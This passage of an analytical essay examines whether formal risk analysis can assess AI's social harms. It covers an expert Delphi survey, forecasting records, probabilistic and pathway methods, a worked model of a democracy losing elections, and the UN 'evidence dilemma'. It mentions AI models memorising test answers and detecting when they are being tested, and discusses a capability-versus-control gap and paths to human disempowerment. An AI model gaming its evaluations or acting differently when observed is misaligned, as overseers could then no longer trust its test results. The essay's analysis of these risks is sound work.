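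The dispute is partly about which prices to use when calculating labour's share. Food prices matter for workers' standard of living because workers bought food, but they produced goods such as cotton cloth, which became much cheaper. Crafts argues for using the prices of everything the economy produced, and Allen did not have good annual figures for those.

If Allen is right, wages can fall behind for 60 years and still catch up. But they caught up because the new machines needed people to run them, so further investment made workers more valuable. Investment in AI that worked without people would not have this effect. If Crafts is right, the episode is not an example of machines taking income from workers, so it is not evidence either way about what happens when a technology does.

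### Opposition to data centres and a letter from the laboratories

Some of the resistance that Jedlička expects has already begun. Many Americans have opposed new data centres near their homes, sometimes in local votes, because they worry about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These opponents helped lead the campaign to slow AI down before prominent people at AI companies joined it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

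Local opposition can stop a data centre, but it has little direct effect on AI's social, political and cultural harms. A town that rejects a data centre may get cleaner air, but the company can build elsewhere, and its models will still affect the town's jobs and news. If so many places refused that computing power became scarce and expensive, AI adoption would slow everywhere, whatever the opponents' reasons.

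On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

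The letter fits Jedlička's idea of a social singularity better than the local opposition does, because its signatories are reacting to something they expect AI to do soon. But they are asking for the means to slow down, and someone would still have to decide later to use them. Axios reports that the signatories think competition keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone, which is the same pressure that drives gradual disempowerment.

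Slower AI development could help with social harms by giving schools, courts and workers more time to adapt. It would not by itself protect a union's bargaining power or stop a government from buying surveillance systems that already exist. The employees' influence may not last. Companies listen to them partly because they would be hard to replace, and they are asking for control over the automation of AI research, the work many of them do.

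## Can formal risk analysis assess social harms?

A government choosing between slowing AI down, protecting its courts and retraining its workers needs some idea of the likelihood and severity of the harm each measure addresses. Engineers and insurers routinely answer such questions about floods and aircraft accidents with formal risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. An analyst can estimate some of these numbers for the loss of free elections, but not the ones needed to judge whether the loss would be a catastrophe.

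### The standard calculation

Imagine a town beside a river. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is a flood, and a century of water-level records suggests that a serious one has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The exposure is whatever the water could reach, in this case 2,000 houses worth $300,000 each, or $600 million in total. The vulnerability is the share of that value a flood would destroy, say 20 percent. So

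expected loss = probability × exposure × vulnerability = 0.01 × $600 million × 0.20 = $1.2 million a year

A flood wall that costs $500,000 a year and prevents most of the damage is therefore a good investment.

Each part of this calculation is harder for social harms. No country has held elections alongside advanced AI for long enough to provide a record like the town's. AI reaches nearly everyone, directly or through other people, so there are few unexposed societies to compare against. Vulnerability depends on the health of courts, newspapers and unions, which nobody can test the way an engineer tests a wall. There is also no agreed way to value the loss.

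Social harms also have more diffuse causes than the flooding of a single river. A government or a protest movement might react to a forecast about democracy and make it wrong, whereas a flood forecast doesn't change the river.

### What 272 experts estimated

Where records are missing, analysts often ask experts for their judgement. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did this for 24 AI risks from a taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. The 272 participants lived in 37 countries, and each had either worked on AI risk or governance for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. They answered from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

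Participants rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five grades of severity to show how likely they thought each grade was by 2030.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

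| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

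"Power centralization" means AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it. "Competitive dynamics" means rival companies or states rush out unsafe systems. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five still had more than a 10 percent chance: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). No risk fell below 5 percent in either scenario.

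The category of false information covers only AI systems that mislead people inadvertently. Deliberate propaganda and surveillance belong to a separate category, disinformation and influence, and the loss of a shared reality has its own. Both categories ranked high when all the participants chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent each). Three of these five are political or informational harms.

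The experts also considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Among industries, they thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed. They agreed much more about extreme cases than about moderate ones. Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement about vulnerability, but Saeri and colleagues think the disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values.

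### What the percentages mean

The intervals in the table show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. The same average can also come from agreement or from sharp disagreement. Eighty people who all say 18 percent produce the same average as 16 who say 90 percent and 64 who say zero. Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed most about the probability of a catastrophe, and describe the results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

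The choice of participants may have raised the figures. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than other AI experts, and each rated the risks they had chosen to specialize in. Of the participants who gave their region, 79 percent were from Europe or North America and only two people were from Africa, so we can learn little from the study about how experts in poorer countries see these dangers.

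Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so each participant imagined a different set. The fall from 18 to 11 percent for power centralization is therefore not an estimate of what any policy would achieve. One participant noticed that estimates for another risk had moved by about five points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of the change came from a preference for round numbers.

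Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability of the 24 risks, and they warn readers not to infer it. That probability depends heavily on how much the risks overlap. If 18 of them each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the other six each had a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89 percent. If one chain of events would trigger them all, the chance would be that of the most likely risk, 21.5 percent. A government therefore cannot learn from the study whether an AI catastrophe in the next few years is unlikely or very likely.

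Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American rules for dams. But a dam engineer can base an estimate on rainfall, the strength of the concrete and the number of people living downstream. The comparison is a good reason to take the experts' worry seriously, but it doesn't make their 10 percent estimate as reliable as an engineer's.

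### Testing the scale

The top grade of the scale groups a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in", although the stock market can lose more than that in a day without comparable harm. The scale describes this level of financial loss as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is less than 0.1 percent of the world's annual output. An expert who relied on the dollar figure would give a very different answer from one who relied on the phrase "economic collapse".

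The participants' written comments show that this was a real problem. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, which would count as a catastrophe even if the economy was flourishing and they all found better jobs afterwards. In other comments, participants put the threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and concluded that cyberattacks and AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Anyone who read the scale this way should have put the chance of catastrophe from fraud close to 100 percent. The published averages may therefore combine near-100-percent estimates for financial losses with much lower estimates for mass death or dictatorship.

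Another participant asked whether to count all the harm in which AI was involved or only the harm that would not have happened without it. The participant's example was a formula doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. It overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. But if the alternative is a blood test that those patients' insurance won't cover, abandoning the formula might not save them. The same question arises for disinformation. If a propaganda office replaces 500 human writers with AI and publishes the same number of lies, AI is involved in all the harm, but almost all of it would have happened anyway.

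The order of the risks is also less certain than it looks, because the average severity of the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. Despite these problems, the survey shows that people who study AI risk put the concentration of power in the same range as weapons and cyberattacks, which is a reason not to treat social harms as a minor subject. It doesn't establish an 18 percent chance of dictatorship, because nobody asked respondents for that probability separately. In a better survey, respondents would estimate the probability of a million deaths, of a $100 billion loss and of a lasting dictatorship in three separate questions.

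A smaller study found a similar order of concerns. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 percent chose the concentration of power, 46 percent disinformation and 32 percent economic disruption. Both panels drew heavily on researchers and policy specialists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

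Ojanen and colleagues used a "Policy Delphi", which is meant to bring out disagreements instead of producing a single forecast. That suits questions about values, which have no correct answer for a group to converge on. Their participants thought the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens a larger say over AI, were among the less likely to happen. If they were right, the scenario with mitigations may be too optimistic about the next five years.

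### Forecasters and their record

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The experts' 18 percent for power centralization is about 50 to 1,800 times as high. But a catastrophe required some 800 million deaths in the tournament estimates and only a $100 billion loss in the Delphi study, so someone could consistently believe both.

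Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent, within an order of magnitude, with those of forecasting platforms, including a forecast of whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. An order of magnitude is a wide margin here, since it is the difference between 18 percent and 1.8 percent. A government might spend heavily to avoid an 18 percent risk but accept a 1.8 percent one.

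Waiting until 2030 will not settle which forecasters were right. Suppose one forecaster gives a certain catastrophe a 2 percent chance and another gives it 18 percent. If it doesn't happen, that favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.2 (0.98 ÷ 0.82). Testing a forecast of 0.01 percent against one of 0.35 percent would take thousands of similar five-year periods. Nobody could score a forecast of authoritarian lock-in by 2030 at all.

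Forecasters' records on more ordinary AI questions offer some indirect evidence. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd had expected more progress than most people, yet he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

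This is a reason to give less weight to the lowest tournament forecasts, particularly if the forecasters expected AI to advance slowly. It doesn't justify accepting the Delphi figures, because revenue and test scores measure how fast AI is improving and spreading, and a person can underestimate that pace while overestimating the damage. For example, chatbots became very persuasive in experiments before anyone could show that they had changed the result of a national election.

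Tournaments could be more useful if they included questions about smaller social harms that occur often enough to score. Forecasters could predict which of 100 democracies will have weaker courts in two years, or how many will close an independent broadcaster. After a few rounds, organizers would know whose forecasts deserved attention. To learn about AI's part in the decline, they could ask for two forecasts for each country, one if its government buys a national surveillance system and one if it doesn't. However, only one of the two could be scored, and governments that buy such systems may differ from others in many ways.

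### Breaking a harm into steps

In probabilistic risk assessment, safety engineers estimate the chance of an accident such as a nuclear meltdown by dividing it into smaller failures that they can study separately. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main pump fails to start one time in 100, and so does the backup pump. If the failures are independent, all three will happen together once in 10 million years. But if both pumps are in the same basement and a single flood can disable them, they might fail together one time in 200. The accident would then happen once in 200,000 years, or 50 times as often.

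*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies this approach to AI. An assessor starts with the features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and traces how they could lead to harm in society. The assessor then assigns each harm to a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, so critics can challenge a particular step instead of the final number. But the method begins with a single AI system, and many social harms come from thousands of organizations using different systems. Social safeguards can also fail together. A government that captures the courts often goes after the press as well, so an analyst who treated the two as independent would greatly underestimate the danger.

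Pathway modelling keeps the steps but usually leaves out the probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, these are a model that can help make a weapon, the weapon's release, and mass injury and death. Chin also describes each risk on seven dimensions:

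- intent: whether someone causes the harm on purpose
- competency: whether the AI does harm by working well or by failing
- entity: whether humans, AI or both are the source
- polarity: whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting
- linearity: whether it follows a direct path or arises from feedback and chain reactions
- reach: whether it stays among those directly involved or spreads to others
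- order: whether it is an immediate effect or a consequence of an earlier one

An attack with a biological weapon is intentional, linear and first-order, and comes from a single agent using a capable model. If AI-assisted repression brought an end to elections, officials would have intended some of that outcome, but it would also involve many agents, feed on itself and follow partly from earlier changes, such as unemployment or distrust. This helps to explain why testing a single model before its release suits the risk of a biological attack much better than the risk of losing elections. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends different tools, including a safety analysis of how a whole system of controls can fail even when no single part is broken.

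Analysts still have to use judgement when they apply the dimensions. Chin classes the reach of weapons attacks as "internalized", meaning that most of the harm stays among the people and organizations involved in the activity. That is a strange description of an attack on the public, and another analyst might well choose the opposite label. The method is most useful for finding steps that people have overlooked, but it can't show which of two pathways is more likely.

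Failure-mode analysis examines how the safeguards in the same sequence could fail. In the standard engineering version, a team lists each way a component can fail and scores each failure for severity, frequency and ease of detection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the idea without the scores. It requires separate evidence for each step towards permanent disempowerment, from handing decisions to AI to losing any realistic way of taking them back.

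The paper also expresses the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here t is time, C_AI is AI's capabilities and C_control is society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop AI systems. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only shorthand. Still, the formula helps to separate whether the gap is growing from whether it is too large, two questions that people often confuse. Control can remain adequate while the gap grows, and the gap may already be too large even if it has stopped growing.

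### Taxonomies, registers and indicators

A taxonomy can show whether an assessment has left something out. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* is based on 86 academic documents, selected from 1,452. Besides its 13 categories of risk, it lists 50 sources of risk, including harm that is difficult to perceive, effects that accumulate and responsibility that nobody can clearly assign. It concludes that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. The literature search covered only publications in English and excluded blogs and newspapers, so it would have missed harms that only journalists or campaigners had described.

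The number of papers about a risk doesn't measure how likely it is, since researchers also choose topics because they are fashionable or funded. Analysts also can't add the categories together, because they overlap. The end of competitive elections, for example, could come under democracy, power, fundamental rights or irreversible change, so a total could count the same loss four times.

National risk registers inform government decisions more directly. The British government's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each emergency and places it on a grid of likelihood and impact, so ministers can compare a pandemic with a power failure when they decide what to prepare for. However, the register is designed for acute events, and the government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that makes other problems worse. A separate category is sensible because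 a ten-year decline in trust does not fit on a grid of emergencies, but officials who prepare only for those emergencies could miss it. They could include AI's social harms in a register by estimating how much worse each existing emergency would be if, say, a third of the public no longer believed official warnings.

Analysts can track indicators without making a forecast, for example by checking whether V-Dem's democracy scores, workers' share of income or the time hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks are getting worse. The United Nations scientific panel recommends similar monitoring of AI systems after their release, using incident reports and anonymous usage data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents. But the panel found no common standard for analysing usage data while protecting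 privacy, and the makers of freely downloadable models often can't see how people use them.

An incident database will also miss harm that produces no incidents, such as fewer people reading local news. Indicators of general decline register such harm but don't identify its cause, and they lead to action only if somebody has decided in advance what level would be alarming. Otherwise a government can explain away each small fall, because each measurement is close to the last.

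### Losing competitive elections, step by step

In an imaginary democracy of 50 million people, the elected government uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. The table divides this process into six steps.

| Step | Can an analyst give it a number? | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The government buys AI for surveillance and control of information | Yes | Public contracts and spending, where governments publish them |
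| 2. The tools weaken the opposition | Partly | In China, more police AI went with a reduction of about a quarter in weather-related unrest |
| 3. Democracy begins a substantial decline | Yes | V-Dem's yearly scores |
| 4. Courts, voters and protesters fail to prevent a breakdown | For the past only | About 80 percent of 99 declines since 1900 ended in breakdown |
| 5. The country doesn't recover soon afterwards | For the past only | About 43 percent of those breakdowns |
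| 6. Competitive elections never return | No | None |

The figure for the fifth step comes from V-Dem's counts. Since 46 percent of all declines reversed after a breakdown, 34 of every 80 breakdowns had no prompt recovery.

Suppose that without AI, this country has a 10 percent chance of starting such a decline in the next five years. The chance that a decline begins, ends in breakdown and is not soon reversed is then

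0.10 × 0.80 × 0.425 = 3.4 percent

The first two steps matter because they could raise all three numbers. If AI made a decline slightly more likely, resistance slightly weaker and recovery somewhat rarer, the result might be

0.12 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 5.1 percent

Three modest changes have raised the risk by half, or 1.7 percentage points. The historical figures are real, but the initial 10 percent and all three increases are invented, and no existing study provides them. The research on police AI in China comes closest, but it measured local unrest in a country that already lacked competitive elections.

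The sixth step is even harder to estimate. If a country that reached this point had a 1 percent chance of never regaining elections, the risk of permanent loss would be 0.05 percent, and if that chance were 50 percent, the risk would be 2.6 percent. History can't narrow this range, because it has no examples of a permanent dictatorship or of one with machines that could replace its soldiers. An analyst can therefore make a rough but defensible estimate of the risk of a serious political disaster, but an estimate of the existential risk depends almost entirely on the guess made at the sixth step.

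Severity can also be partly quantified. In ten years without competitive elections, this country would lose 500 million person-years of self-government, so the 1.7 percentage points of risk that AI adds would amount to an expected loss of 8.5 million. This unit is adequate for comparing two ways of protecting elections, such as stronger courts and limits on surveillance, but not for deciding whether either is worth more than a new hospital. The calculation also covers only one way that competitive elections could be lost. A military coup or a foreign influence campaign would need its own table, and some of the same safeguards would appear in each.

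The exercise is still more informative than a single estimate for "power centralization", because it shows which research would help most. Studies of whether surveillance technology weakens courts and opposition parties in democracies would replace some of the guesses in the second, fourth and fifth steps with evidence, which another survey about the probability of catastrophe would not do.

### The evidence dilemma

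Such studies take years, so a government may have to decide before they are finished. The United Nations panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". The panel has 40 members from every region of the world and published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI.

Accounts of the dilemma differ. According to UN News (2026), the technology may have changed by the time enough data exist. Faster research would reduce this problem of outdated evidence. A United Nations press release (2026) warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. If the damage is permanent, the clearest evidence would be the catastrophe itself, and faster research would help only if it could detect the harm early.

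Ojanen and colleagues trace the problem to David Collingridge, who argued in the early 1980s that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, and that by then it is hard to regulate.

Several features of AI lengthen the delay. Companies know much more about their models than outsiders do, and mostly design the safety tests themselves. Models can memorize the answers to published tests, and increasingly detect when they are being tested. These problems mainly affect research on dangerous capabilities. For social harms, the more important problem is that researchers poorly understand, according to the panel, how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on civic participation, social cohesion or people's shared ability to establish facts.

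The panel also lists the real-world effects of AI governance as a gap. Dozens of laws, standards and company policies exist, but few researchers have measured whether they work. This is a serious problem for the Delphi study's scenario with mitigations, because experts had to estimate the benefit of largely untested measures. Evidence about AI's impacts also comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries, and economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. Countries with weak courts and large informal economies may have the least research to draw on even though they may face the greatest danger. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its future reports are unlikely to cover coups by automated forces in much detail.

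Uncertainty of this kind doesn't by itself justify either waiting or acting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, says in the press release that there is currently no scientific guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He is right, but many technologies lack such a guarantee, and a legislature can't work out how much to spend from the lack of one.

A legislature can make some progress by calculating how much competitive elections would have to be worth to justify spending money to protect them. Suppose the imaginary democracy could spend $500 million on independent courts, secure voting and limits on surveillance, and that this would reduce the chance of losing competitive elections by one percentage point. The programme is worth its cost if keeping those elections is worth at least $50 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.01), or $1,000 for each of the country's 50 million people. Legislators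 can decide whether democracy is worth more than that without putting an exact price on it. If the programme reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the figure would be $10,000 a person, and legislators would have much more reason to ask for better evidence before funding it.
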